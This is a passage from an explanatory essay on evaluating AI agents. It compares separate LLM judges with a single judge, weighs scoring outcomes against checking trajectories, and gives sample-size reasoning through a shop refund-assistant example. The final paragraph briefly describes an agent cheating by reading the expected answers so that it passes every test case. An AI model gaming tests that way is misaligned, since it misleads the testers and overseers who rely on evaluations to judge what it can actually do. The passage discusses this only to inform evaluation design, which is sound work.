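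There is some evidence that separate verdicts find more faults than one overall judgement. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) split an evaluation into seven scores, including whether the agent fulfilled the goal, selected suitable tools and worked efficiently, and used a separately prompted language model to judge each one. Human experts had marked 281 errors in 59 recorded runs of a research system. The separate judges found 267 of them (95%), while a single judge with one general prompt found at most 154 (55%). A judge could find every error by flagging everything, so its agreement with people also matters. The separate judges' scores agreed with people's 73% of the time on average.

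### The case for scoring outcomes alone

Scoring the outcome takes much less work than checking the evidence. A tester can check the refund with one query to the payment system. Before anyone can check the evidence, somebody must decide what the agent ought to have known before each action, as Lin and colleagues did for hundreds of cases.

Checking only the result also avoids penalising unexpected methods. Some evaluation software compares an agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, and Jia and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this marks down valid trajectories that differ from the reference. For example, an assistant might confirm a duplicate charge from a bank notice that the test's designer had forgotten about. Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by accepting any order of steps that respects the dependencies between them, but their program can still recognise only the kinds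 of evidence its designers allowed for.

Testers can also catch many faults that people attribute to the process by defining the outcome more broadly. If the tester compares the shop's entire accounts before and after the run, a second refund or an unwanted order will show up. If the tester records the cost and time of each run, needless calls will show up in those figures, and nobody has to decide which calls were necessary. This seems the best way to handle the objection in Theory of Agent in most deployments. A developer who is training a model has more reason to look at the calls themselves.

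Scoring outcomes can also expose missing evidence if the test includes enough cases in which the check matters. Suppose the policy forbids one refund in 50, and the assistant never reads the policy. Over 20 randomly chosen complaints, the assistant has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of making no mistakes. Over 200, the chance is about 2%. The tester will need far fewer complaints if they deliberately include some that the policy excludes. Checking the trajectory is worth the extra effort when such cases are rare or hard to think of in advance, and when one mistake would be serious. A shop could reasonably score most of its assistant's work by outcome and check the evidence only for large refunds.

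Adding test cases doesn't help against cheating in the same way. If the agent can read the expected answers, it can pass the two-hundredth case as easily as the first. The tester has to read the trajectories or keep the answers somewhere the agent can't reach.
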